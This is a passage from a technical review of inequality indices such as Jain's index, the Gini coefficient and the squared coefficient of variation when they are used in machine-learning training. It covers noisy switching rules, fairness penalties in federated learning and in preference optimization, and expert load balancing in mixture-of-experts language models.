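If many groups share a true accuracy a and each has m examples, noise alone produces a squared CV of about (1 − a)/(am) on accuracies and a/((1 − a)m) on error rates. In this example the values are 0.0025 and 0.04, so the expected J is about 0.998 on accuracies but only 0.96 on error rates.

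With 100 groups, a level rule that favours weak groups until J on error rates reaches 0.98 would almost never switch off, even though there is nothing to correct, because J would reach 0.98 by chance in fewer than one round in a thousand. With five groups, J is slightly higher on average and varies more. The rule would then be on in roughly six rounds out of ten, favouring whichever groups had high error rates by chance.

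The problem gets worse as the model improves. With a true accuracy of 0.98 and 100 examples per group, the expected J on error rates is only about 0.67. Raising it to 0.99 would take nearly 5,000 examples per group, compared with about 400 at an accuracy of 0.8.

With a trend rule, noise raises the Gini coefficient in both windows, so much of the distortion cancels when the rule subtracts one window's average from the other's. It does not cancel completely if accuracy is changing. When every group has the same true accuracy and 100 examples, noise alone gives a Gini coefficient (in the version Liu uses) of about 0.056 at an accuracy of 0.5 and 0.028 at 0.8, so the coefficient would fall as accuracy rose, with no change in true inequality.

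### Smoothing, hysteresis and delay

Averaging J over several rounds reduces its variation but not its bias. If noise lowers the expected J for equal groups from 1 to 0.96 in each round, the average will also be about 0.96. It is better to average each group's error rate over the rounds and then compute J. With new test examples in each of ten rounds and a model that barely changes, this raises the expected J from 0.96 to 0.996.

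Averaging removes this error only if each round uses new examples. In a fixed validation set, a group that happens to have unusually hard examples will have them in every round. The developer can still estimate the variance that noise should cause, about a(1 − a)/m, and subtract it from the observed variance before computing the index. The developer can also simulate groups of the same sizes with no real differences between them, and set the threshold below the values of J that they typically produce.

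*Hysteresis* means using separate thresholds for switching on and off, as many thermostats do. In the example with 100 groups, a rule could switch on when J on error rates falls below 0.93 and off when it rises above 0.95. Between these values it keeps its current setting, so small fluctuations don't make it switch repeatedly. Both thresholds have to be below the noise level of 0.96, because the rule would never switch off if equal groups couldn't reach the upper one. A minimum time between switches has a similar effect, and FEN's controller has one because it chooses only every 25 or 50 steps.

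All of these remedies slow the rule down. A moving average that gives each new measurement a weight of 0.1 uses information that is nine rounds old on average. FedGA's two windows cause a similar lag, and reweighting may then take several rounds to change a group's accuracy. If the rule reacts too late, it can keep favouring a group that has already caught up. The developer has to choose a window long enough to average out the noise but much shorter than the time the groups' accuracies take to change.

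A fixed schedule avoids measuring the index. *FAIR-FATE* (2022) smooths the contribution of clients whose updates are fairer than the current model, and increases the weight of that contribution exponentially during training. As in FedGA, the model learns the main task first and fairness later, but the timing does not depend on noisy accuracies. A schedule can't respond if inequality rises unexpectedly, but it is still the natural baseline for any switching rule, because a trigger that does no better than a well-chosen starting round doesn't justify its extra settings.

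## What happens when an index becomes part of the training loss?

When an index is part of the training loss, every gradient step depends on the index's slope, which is how much the index changes when an outcome changes slightly. A switching rule uses the index only to choose between procedures.

Accuracy is a poor input for an index in the training loss. It changes only when a prediction flips, so its slope is almost always zero. Researchers therefore compute the index on smoother quantities such as losses, numerical predictions or preference margins.

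### Constraint, penalty or factor

There are three ways to combine an index with the average loss F. For Jain's index J, they are:

- constraint: minimize F, subject to J ≥ c
- penalty: minimize F + λ · (1 − J)
- factor: minimize F / J^γ

Unlike a constraint, which has no effect while the model meets it comfortably, a penalty always affects training. Its coefficient λ sets how much average loss the developer would accept for a gain in equality. With a factor, this trade-off changes during training. A step on the penalty form moves the parameters along −∇F + λ∇J, where ∇ denotes a gradient, and a step on the factor form moves them along −∇F + γ(F/J)∇J. The factor's weight on equality is proportional to F, so it shrinks as the model improves.

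In *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, Alabi (2019) studies the constraint form in general and lists the Gini index among its uses. One of Alabi's algorithms replaces the constrained problem with a series of easier ones, each minimizing a weighted sum of the groups' losses. Alabi notes that many solvers for such sums accept only non-negative weights. An inequality index can produce a negative weight for the best-served group, because raising the smallest loss makes the losses more equal. Minimizing the sum would then favor making the model worse for that group.

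A penalty can have the same effect. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *Fairness Regularization in Federated Learning*, examine a loss that penalizes the variance of the clients' losses L:

F + (λ/2n) · Σ(Lᵢ − F)²

The slope of this expression with respect to one client's loss is [1 + λ(Lᵢ − F)]/n, which is negative if the client's loss is more than 1/λ below the average. Suppose three clients have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, and λ is 5. The average is 0.6, so the bracketed term is −1 for the first two clients. If training could change each loss separately, it would raise those two losses.

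Kharaghani and colleagues' definition of fairness compares only models whose average loss is within a tolerance of the best achievable. This excludes finished models that perform equally badly for everyone, but it doesn't change the gradient during training. An inequality penalty also complicates federated learning, because a client needs the average loss of all clients to compute its own update. It can use the outdated average from the previous round or wait for an extra exchange with the server.

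A better-behaved alternative is q-FFL, the objective behind q-FedAvg. With q = 1 and equal client weights, it minimizes half the mean of the squared losses. That mean equals F²/J, so the solution is the same as for the factor form with γ = ½. The objective favours equality, but its slope with respect to a client's loss is Lᵢ/n, which is never negative, so raising a client's loss never improves the objective.

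### When "J at least c" is a convex constraint

If a problem is convex, a solver that keeps improving its solution will end up at the best one. This requires a convex set of allowed solutions, meaning that any average of two allowed solutions is also allowed. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, show that a lower limit on Jain's index has this property when the outcomes are non-negative. Rearranging J ≥ c gives

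√(cn) · √(Σx²) ≤ Σx

The second square root is the length of the outcome vector. When we average two outcome vectors, the total of the result is the average of their totals, and its length is at most the average of their lengths. So if both vectors satisfy the inequality, their average does too. The allowed vectors form a cone around the line on which all outcomes are equal, and a higher c makes the cone narrower.

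In the running example, four groups have an accuracy of 0.9 and the fifth has 0.5. With c = 0.95, the left side is 2.179 × 1.868 = 4.07 and the right side is 4.1, so the vector is just inside the cone.

Sundar and colleagues apply the constraint to a damaged power network, where an operator must decide whose electricity to cut. Each customer's outcome is linear in the operator's decisions, so adding the constraint keeps a convex problem convex. They also prove that tightening the constraint never improves the best achievable total, which makes it easy to search for an acceptable trade-off.

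A neural network's outcomes are not linear in its weights, so the cone in outcome space can correspond to a set of any shape in weight space. Even when the losses are convex, this set can be disconnected. In the earlier example with client losses of (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², J is at least 0.95 only when w is within 0.12 of zero or more than 8.6 away from it, so the allowed weights form three separate intervals.

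### A floor under welfare

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, obtain a convex problem by setting a minimum for welfare instead of a maximum for inequality. They ask which model a cautious person would choose without knowing which of the affected people they would be. If bᵢ is the benefit person i gets from the model's prediction, they minimize the loss subject to

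(1/n) · Σ bᵢ^α ≥ τ, with α between 0 and 1

In their linear regression, the benefit is the prediction minus the true value, plus 1, so it is linear in the model's parameters, as the prediction is. Since b^α rises more slowly as b grows, the average on the left is a concave function of the parameters, and the parameters for which it is at least τ form a convex set. The squared error is also convex, so a solver can find the exact optimum. For yes-or-no decisions, Heidari and colleagues prove that any benefits assigned to the four combinations of prediction and truth can be written as a linear function of the prediction.

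Among models with the same mean benefit, their measure gives the same ranking as the Atkinson index with ε = 1 − α. They describe their method as the first computationally feasible way to limit inequality between individuals. But under the same conditions, directly limiting the Atkinson index would also give a convex constraint. The index is at most *a* exactly when E ≥ (1 − *a*)μ, where the equally distributed equivalent E is concave and the mean μ is linear.

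The stronger argument for a welfare floor is that raising someone's benefit can never violate it. In one of their examples, model A gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and model D gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. Every inequality index ranks A above D, even though four of the five people are better off under D and the other loses only 0.02. The welfare measure ranks D above A.

Heidari and colleagues tested the floor on the COMPAS data and on a dataset of neighbourhood crime rates. Raising τ consistently lowered the Atkinson index but also reduced accuracy. The models met high floors largely by raising the intercept, a constant added to every prediction. This makes benefits look more equal without narrowing any gap. For instance, adding 1 to benefits of 0.5 and 1.5 raises Jain's index from 0.80 to 0.94. On COMPAS, the floor could eventually give almost everyone the favourable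 label because, unlike a floor on accuracy, it counted an undeserved favourable prediction as a larger benefit (1.5) than a correct prediction (1).

### The Gini coefficient at ties

The Gini coefficient adds up absolute differences, |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so it has no derivative where two outcomes are equal. If two groups both have an outcome of 0.9, the slope of the coefficient with respect to either outcome is −0.28 just below the tie and +0.28 just above it.

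The Gini index has no derivative where two outcomes tie, but software can simply pick a value for the slope there. The bigger problem in practice is that the slope doesn't shrink as the outcomes approach each other, so steps of a fixed size will carry them past the tie and back again. The slope of Jain's index, by contrast, falls smoothly to zero at equality.

Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *GraphGini*, avoid the kink by using squares. They train networks on graphs of connected people, for example to predict who will default on a loan. The network represents each person by a list of numbers, z, and similar people should have similar lists. Their version of the Gini coefficient weights the difference between two people by their similarity, sᵢⱼ, and divides the sum by the total size of the lists. In training they replace it with

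½ · ΣΣ sᵢⱼ · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

They present this expression as an upper bound on their Gini coefficient, but the proof mixes squared and unsquared distances and drops the denominator, and the bound can fail. Halving every number in every list leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged but divides the expression by four, so repeated halving eventually takes the expression below the coefficient. Training can therefore reduce the expression by shrinking all the lists, without affecting inequality.

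On credit data for 30,000 people, the replacement fell from about 39,000 with an ordinary network to 220 with GraphGini, compared with 1,930 for the best rival method. Predictions were equally good in all three cases. On income data, the replacement fell from about 369,000 to 20,500, with a small loss in prediction quality. Training therefore reduced the quantity it targeted, but the Gini coefficient may not have fallen by a similar proportion. The published loss has a minus sign in front of the replacement, which would make training increase it. The sign is probably a misprint, since the replacement fell so sharply.

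### Why a difference is more stable than a ratio

Some inequality indices divide results at one end of the distribution by results at the other. In *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness*, Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) start from one such ratio, the average loss of the worst-served clients divided by that of the best-served. They found it too unstable to optimize directly.

The ratio a/b changes by 1/b per unit of a and by −a/b² per unit of b. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.01, these slopes are 100 and −5,000. A small change in b therefore has a large effect on the update, and raising the loss of the best-served clients lowers the ratio 50 times as fast as lowering the loss of the worst-served. The Gini coefficient and Jain's index are less extreme because their denominators approach zero only when all the losses do.

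Nakakita and colleagues minimize a difference instead:

a − φb, with φ from 0 up to but not including 1

The difference a − φb has slope 1 in the highest losses, a, and −φ in the lowest, b, so reducing the highest losses always counts for more than raising the lowest. The ratio a/b equals φ + (a − φb)/b, so a bound on the difference also bounds the ratio as long as b stays within known positive limits. At φ = 0, the method minimizes only the loss of the worst-served clients.

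They prove that at the exact solution, the ratio never rises as φ increases. Their proof also shows that a, the loss of the worst-served clients, never falls, so the ratio can fall only if its denominator rises. In theory, then, any gain in relative fairness over φ = 0 comes from levelling down.

The experiments were more favourable. They used 100 clients and small neural networks on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In this table, Scaff-PD is the method with φ = 0, Scaff-PD-IA uses the difference, and FedAvg and Scaffold are ordinary training methods.

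| Data and method | Average accuracy | Worst 20% | Best 20% | Loss ratio | Gini of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Scaff-PD | 88.37% | 82.04% | 94.36% | 2.567 | 0.1870 |
| MNIST, Scaff-PD-IA | 90.05% | 84.83% | 95.23% | 2.483 | 0.1802 |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 17.04% | 0.06% | 39.37% | 2.135 | 0.1587 |
| CIFAR-10, Scaffold | 13.65% | 0.00% | 34.53% | 1.612 | 0.1013 |
| CIFAR-10, Scaff-PD | 36.82% | 24.52% | 47.92% | 1.187 | 0.0345 |
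| CIFAR-10, Scaff-PD-IA | 36.93% | 25.04% | 47.52% | 1.167 | 0.0307 |

On MNIST, the difference improved accuracy at both ends of the distribution. The theorem can't explain this, because it describes exact solutions for the training losses, and these results are on held-out data from networks that were not trained to an exact solution. The new term may just have helped the optimization. On CIFAR-10 the gains are tiny. The same data also contain a real case of a worse model getting a better index value. Scaffold looks more equal than FedAvg on both measures, although its accuracy is lower on average and at both ends.

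### Jain's index on preference margins

Two recent studies put Jain's index into the loss for language models. Both compute it on preference margins, with one entry in the outcome vector for each pair of responses.

The usual loss for a pair with margin m is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct ranking. The rewards can come from a separate reward model or, in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), from the language model itself. In DPO, the reward for a response is k · log(π/π_ref), where π is the response's probability under the language model, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference model, and k is a constant.

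*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats margins as resources to share evenly among the pairs. It uses a family of measures that Lan and colleagues developed in network engineering, normally at β = −1, where the measure equals nJ, the number of pairs times Jain's index. One version of the loss subtracts 0.1 times this measure from the usual loss. Because the measure is nJ rather than J, the strength of this term depends on the number of pairs, and a given change in J changes the loss 32 times as much with 256 pairs as with eight.

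The motivation is that ordinary reward models score some kinds of data higher than others. In a set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average reward in the helpfulness data was −1.39 for preferred responses and −2.26 for rejected ones. In the harmlessness data, the averages were −4.15 and −5.23. A model trained on these rewards could gain more from being helpful than from being harmless.

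The index doesn't target this gap, however. The average margins, 0.87 and 1.08, are nearly equal, with a Jain's index of 0.99. Adding 3 to every reward in the harmlessness data would close most of the gap without changing any margin. Ouyang and colleagues nonetheless found that, after training with the fairness term, the two kinds of data had more similar rewards and there were smaller differences between more and less stereotypical sentences, improvements that the formula alone doesn't explain.

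The reward models ranked responses about as well with the fairness term as without it. On the benchmark Reward Bench, accuracy was 78.11% without the term, 78.38% with the measure added to the loss and 77.50% with the loss multiplied by the measure.

The results for language models trained with DPO were more striking. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's answers above those of a reference model, with an optional correction for length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. R-DPO is an existing method that discourages long answers.

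| Starting model and method | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, DPO | 16.71% | 14.23% | 6.46 |
| LLaMA3, R-DPO | 20.87% | 11.16% | 6.48 |
| LLaMA3, added measure | 20.48% | 15.74% | 6.70 |
| LLaMA3, multiplied measure | 21.10% | 16.96% | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 18.93% | 13.18% | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5, R-DPO | 19.95% | 10.15% | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5, added measure | 21.05% | 15.25% | 7.24 |
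| Qwen2.5, multiplied measure | 19.72% | 14.53% | 7.00 |

Both versions beat DPO on every score, though R-DPO matches or beats one of them in several cases. These benchmarks measure answer quality, so the scores are only indirect evidence about fairness.

### A sign that points the wrong way

The multiplied version has a more serious problem. Its published loss is

−(mean of log σ(m)) · f^γ

where f is the fairness measure. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the first part of the loss is positive. At the reported settings, β = −1 and γ = 0.5, the factor is √(nJ), which is also positive and *grows* with equality. Minimizing the product therefore rewards a lower Jain's index. If the average loss for four pairs stays at 0.5 while J falls from 1 to 0.25, the factor falls from 2 to 1 and the total loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

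The mistake comes from starting with the goal of maximizing utility times fairness, which works only when utility is positive. The average log-probability is negative, so dividing by the fairness factor instead of multiplying would correct the mistake.

If the experiments used the published formula, rewarding equal margins and rewarding unequal margins both improved on DPO by similar amounts, so equality probably did not cause the improvement. If the code used the opposite sign, the formula is only a misprint. The scores are compatible with either explanation.

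Ouyang and colleagues also varied β in the added version, from −5 to 10, with LLaMA3. This range runs from an index dominated by the largest margins to one dominated by the smallest, yet the length-corrected win rate stayed between 19.72% and 20.48%, against 16.71% for DPO. They see this as evidence that their method is robust. But since it made so little difference which margins the index emphasized, the benefit may come from something all the settings share, such as a general restraint on the margins of easy pairs. The weight of the term mattered more, with performance rising and then falling as they increased it from 0 to 0.15.

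### Self-Debias

*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Jain's index to train models to detect and correct stereotypes in their own reasoning. Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns from 10,000 questions with unbiased explanations, including examples of correcting a biased answer. The second uses preference pairs, in which two lines of reasoning start the same way but one continues fairly and the other with a stereotype. In the third, the model generates new pairs from 5,000 unlabelled questions.

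The last two stages use the loss

L_SC + 0.25 · [−(mean of log σ(r)) − 0.1 · log J(r)]

Here L_SC is the loss from the first stage and r is the list of margins in a batch of eight pairs. The J term is meant to prevent the model from reaching large margins on easy pairs while biases that are harder to remove persist.

For Qwen3-8B, the average score on six bias benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks rose from 77.5 to 81.7. The first stage, which doesn't use Jain's index, raised it to 80.6. The second stage, which introduced the index, added only 0.2 points, nearly all of it from the reasoning benchmarks. The average over the six bias benchmarks rose from 77.6 to 77.7 in that stage. The third stage kept the index and added the remaining 0.9 points, but it also introduced new data.

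None of the reported ablations removes only the Jain term. Feng and colleagues compared whole responses with partial ones, removed the explicit reasoning and the filter for new data, and left out the self-correction examples. They also varied the 0.25 weight that scales the preference loss and the Jain term together. The index's contribution is therefore unknown, though they could have measured it by setting its own weight of 0.1 to zero.

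The results for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, can't be relied on. Without self-correction, 31 of the 32 benchmark scores for its trained versions match Qwen3-8B's to one decimal place, even though Llama started at 52.3, far below Qwen. Two different models would almost never match so closely, so the table probably contains a copying error.

### What happens to negative margins

Negative margins are common even after training. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models ranked about 74% of the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs correctly, so about a quarter of the margins were negative.

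To see the effect on the Jain term, let S be the sum of B margins and Q the sum of their squares. Then

−log J = log B + log Q − log S²

and its derivative with respect to one margin is

2rᵢ/Q − 2/S

A gradient step moves the margin in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to 2/S − 2rᵢ/Q. If S is positive, the step raises every margin below Q/S, the same threshold as for Jain's index on accuracies. Feng and colleagues give the batch average as the threshold because their derivation confuses the mean of the squares with the square of the mean. The correct threshold, Q/S, equals the average divided by J, so the term also raises some margins that are above average.

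For margins of 3, 1, 1 and −1, S is 4, Q is 12 and J is 0.33. The pushes on these margins are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, so the pair the model gets wrong receives the strongest upward push, as intended.

Reversing all the signs gives margins of −3, −1, −1 and 1. J is still 0.33, because squaring the sum removes its sign, but the pushes are now 0, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.67. The term lowers three of the margins toward the worst one, and the strongest push is against the only pair that the model ranks correctly. If all four margins reached −3, J would be at its maximum of 1, with every pair in the wrong order.

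The preference loss pushes the other way, but its slope is at most 1/B per pair, so it may not be strong enough. As S approaches zero from either side, −log J rises without limit, which creates a barrier between batches with negative and positive sums. The added version by Ouyang and colleagues uses J without the logarithm, so it has no such barrier, but its direction also reverses when S is negative.

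J is undefined when all the margins are zero, as they normally are at the start of DPO. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the initial model, so the two models start out giving each response the same probability, and every reward is log 1 = 0.

Margins just above zero also cause problems, because J is scale-invariant and halving every margin therefore doubles the slope of −log J. If eight margins average 0.01, a Jain term with a weight of 0.1 pushes a pair with zero margin 40 times as hard as the preference loss does.

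Neither paper explains how it handles negative margins. Ouyang and colleagues require their measure to be continuous only for non-negative values, but they apply it to margins, which can be negative. At β = 0.5, one of the settings they tested, the formula takes the square root of each pair's share of the total, and the result is not a real number if the share is negative. Feng and colleagues say that J ranges from 1/B to 1, but this holds only for non-negative values; margins of 1 and −1, for example, give a J of 0.

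One remedy is to compute the index on σ(r), the probability of the correct ranking, which is always positive. At the start of DPO, every probability is 0.5, so J is 1 and its slope is zero. Margins of 3, 1, 1 and −1 give a J of 0.88, and the reversed margins give 0.64, so the two batches no longer tie. The push also no longer reverses, because the sum of the probabilities is always positive. A batch in which every pair has the same low probability would still score 1, so the preference loss would still have to raise the probabilities.

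## What has load balancing in mixture-of-experts models shown?

Developers of language models put an inequality index in the training loss in 2017, years before the work on preference margins. The index measured inequality in the amount of work that different parts of a model received, rather than in results for people.

### How a few experts take over

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a *router* scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them per token.

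Without correction, the router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) explains that this imbalance reinforces itself. The favoured experts get more training and improve faster, so the router chooses them even more often, and most of the other parameters are wasted. Uneven loads also slow training, because developers usually spread the experts over many processors, and the others have to wait for the busiest one.

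### The squared coefficient of variation as a penalty

Shazeer and colleagues first penalized unequal *importance*, which is the sum of the weights that the router gives an expert over a batch of examples. The penalty is

w · CV²

where w is a weight that the developer sets by hand. Since J = 1 / (1 + CV²), the penalty equals w · (1/J − 1), which is Jain's index in another form.

Suppose the router divides 100 tokens among four experts as 40, 30, 20 and 10. The mean is 25 and the variance is 125, so CV² = 125 / 625 = 0.2. Jain's index is 100² / (4 × 3,000) = 0.833, and 1 / 0.833 − 1 is also 0.2. If one token moves from the busiest expert to the least busy, CV² falls to 0.177. If all the tokens go to one expert, it rises to 3.

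An inequality index suits load balancing better than it suits accuracy. The total number of tokens is fixed, so the router cannot equalize the experts' loads by only reducing the larger ones, and no expert can receive a negative number of tokens.

Experts with equal importance can still receive different numbers of examples, because one may get a few with large weights and another many with small ones. Shazeer and colleagues therefore applied the same formula to the *load*, the number of examples each expert receives. A count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, but their router adds random noise to its scores, which let them replace the count with a smooth estimate. For each expert, they summed over all examples the probability that the expert would be chosen if the router redrew only that expert's noise.

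Both penalties were tested on a language model with 256 experts, four of which processed each word. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The values of J in this table were calculated from the CV.

| Weight on importance | Weight on load | Perplexity | CV of load | J of load | Busiest expert's load, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
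| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 3.01 | 0.099 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 0.17 | 0.972 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 0.04 | 0.998 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 0.11 | 0.988 | 1.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 0.02 | 1.000 | 1.07 |

Without a penalty, the load was as concentrated as if the router had split it equally among about 25 of the 256 experts. Every version of the penalty lowered perplexity by about four points. Raising both weights from 0.01 to 1.0 evened out the load further but left perplexity at 35.7. The models were recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

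### A product instead of a square

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, replaced the two penalties with one:

α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. Only the probabilities have a useful gradient. If Pᵢ = fᵢ for every expert, the penalty is αN · Σfᵢ² = α/J, which is again a form of Jain's index. In the four-expert example it is 1.2α.

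The penalty can be misleading when the experts' shares of tokens don't match their average router probabilities. Fedus and colleagues state that uniform routing minimizes it, but *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing is not the global minimum. Suppose a router with two experts and four tokens prefers expert A by 0.51 to 0.49 for three tokens and expert B by 1 to 0 for the fourth. A's share of tokens is 0.75 and its average probability is 0.3825, while B's are 0.25 and 0.6175. The penalty is 0.88α, less than the α for perfect balance, although A gets three times as many tokens as B.

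The gradient is still useful because it is computed with the shares held fixed and lowers the router's probabilities for the busier expert. But the penalty's value is a poor measure of balance, so researchers often report an inequality index instead. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) uses Jain's index and finds that expert use is most even in a model's first layers. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) uses the Gini coefficient and Shannon entropy.

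Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main loss. They also capped the number of tokens an expert could process at a multiple of the average load. With a multiple of 1.25, each expert in the four-expert example could process 31 tokens, so nine of the 40 tokens sent to the busiest expert would pass to the next layer unprocessed. In their experiments, this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

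### Balancing without a main penalty

A strong penalty competes with the language objective, because its gradient changes the same router that has to learn which expert suits which token. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, varied α from 0 to 0.01. Small values led to routing collapse, and large ones made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Their team, at the company DeepSeek, instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which experts the router selects:

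```
for each batch:
    for each token:
        select the K experts with the highest (score + bias)
        weight their outputs by score alone
    train on the batch
    for each expert:
        if its load was above average:  bias = bias - 0.001
        if its load was below average:  bias = bias + 0.001
```

This rule uses no inequality index, because an index could not show which expert's bias to lower.

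Wang and colleagues measured balance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. In the four-expert example, this excess is 0.6. For a model with one billion parameters, the biases reduced the excess from 0.72 to 0.04 and perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50. With three billion parameters, the excess fell from 0.52 to 0.04 and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. Perplexity fell by less than 1% in both models, despite the large improvement in balance.

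DeepSeek-V3 combines these biases with a very weak penalty (α = 0.0001) on imbalance within a single sequence of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps this combination.

Wang and colleagues compared a penalty defined on single sequences with biases updated from whole batches, so their results do not show whether models improved because the penalty's gradient was removed or because balance was computed over more tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test that separates the two factors. For models with one billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with a penalty on each sequence, 2.253 with a penalty on each batch, and 2.253 with biases. For three billion parameters, the losses were 2.085, 2.080 and 2.080. In these tests, the whole advantage of biases over the sequence penalty came from computing balance over a larger set of tokens.

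### The set over which evenness is computed

Suppose a batch contains a 100-token page of code and a 100-token page of poetry. The router divides the code equally between experts A and B, and the poetry between C and D. Over the whole batch every expert gets 50 tokens, so CV² is 0. Within each page the loads are 50, 50, 0 and 0, so CV² is 1. Penalizing CV² within each page would push the router to spread code over all four experts, whereas penalizing it over the whole batch would let the experts specialize.

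Many developers were using the stricter version unintentionally. Training software splits a large batch among processors, each of which may handle only a few sequences, often from one source. Most open-source programs computed the penalty separately on each processor and averaged the results. In *Demons in the Detail*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added up the experts' token counts across processors before computing the penalty. The table shows how the models changed as more sequences entered the calculation. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics, both scored as the percentage of correct answers.

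| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 | 13.57 |
| 3.4 billion | 32 | 8.062 | 42.08 | 15.01 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 | 15.31 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| 43 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

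DeepSeek's biases were just as sensitive to the number of sequences used to update them. The smallest model had a perplexity of 8.521 when Qiu and colleagues updated the biases from four sequences, and 8.080 when they used 512.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a larger set helps because its text is more varied or because more tokens give a less noisy estimate of the load. They computed the penalty on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than the original four sequences. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with all 512 sequences, so the benefit came mostly from the variety of the text.

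Weakening the penalty instead did little to lower perplexity. With four sequences, reducing its weight from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and a weight of 0.001 gave 8.159.

The experts also specialized more with the broad penalty. Many received over 20% of the mathematics tokens, whereas with the narrow penalty no expert received more than 15% of the tokens from code, mathematics or English literature.

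Increasing the number of sequences the penalty covers partway through training recovered only part of the benefit. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 when the penalty covered two sequences throughout and 7.199 when it covered 512. Switching from two to 512 after the first 10,000 steps gave 7.283, just over half of the improvement from using 512 throughout, and later switches gave less. Liu found that delaying an intervention helped in federated learning, but a router seems to settle early, so a rule that waits for a plateau before switching could act too late.

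The broad penalty slowed training of the largest model by 5.8%, mostly because the load on individual processors became less even. Adding a narrow penalty with 1% of the main weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. Developers have since adopted broader balancing in different forms. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Qwen3 as using a penalty on the whole batch, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL as using biases.

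### Does more evenness make a better model?

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained 98 small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, which made it easy to see whether experts specialized. They compared four balancing methods and sets of one to 64 sequences. With a large enough set, all four methods worked well, with little difference between them.

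Falke and colleagues then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. The models balanced over larger sets predicted new text better, especially mathematics and scientific papers. The overall evenness of expert use did not reflect this difference, since it was about 0.96 in all the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The benefit depended on letting experts process all their tokens. When the researchers capped the load in the small models, the harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization.

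Two studies from November 2026 suggest that encouraging equal use of experts can also have drawbacks. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) examines a simplified setting where each expert's correct share is known. In that setting, encouraging equal use sometimes made training less likely to succeed, even when equal shares were correct.

In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) changed each bias in proportion to the expert's deviation from the average load, instead of by a fixed step. A lasting imbalance then builds up a large correction, while random fluctuations between batches mostly cancel out. They trained models with 64 experts on books and switched to computer code halfway through. At the end, the busiest expert's excess load was 6.08 without balancing, 1.27 with a penalty, 0.80 with DeepSeek's rule and 0.40 with theirs. Perplexity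 was between 3.29 and 3.31 in all four cases, even though about 16% of the experts received almost no tokens when there was no balancing. Balancing did not bring the large gain in quality seen in 2017, though Hou and Yurtsever ran the version without balancing only once.

They also took OLMoE, an existing model trained with a penalty, and continued its training on code:

| Balancing method | Excess load of busiest expert | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier kind of text | MMLU |
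|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| Penalty | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
| DeepSeek's biases | 1.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 46% |
| Proportional biases | 0.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 | 46% |

All four versions learned code equally well, but the two with the most even loads lost more of what the model had learned earlier. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that balancing sends code to experts that had specialized in other subjects and overwrites what they had learned.

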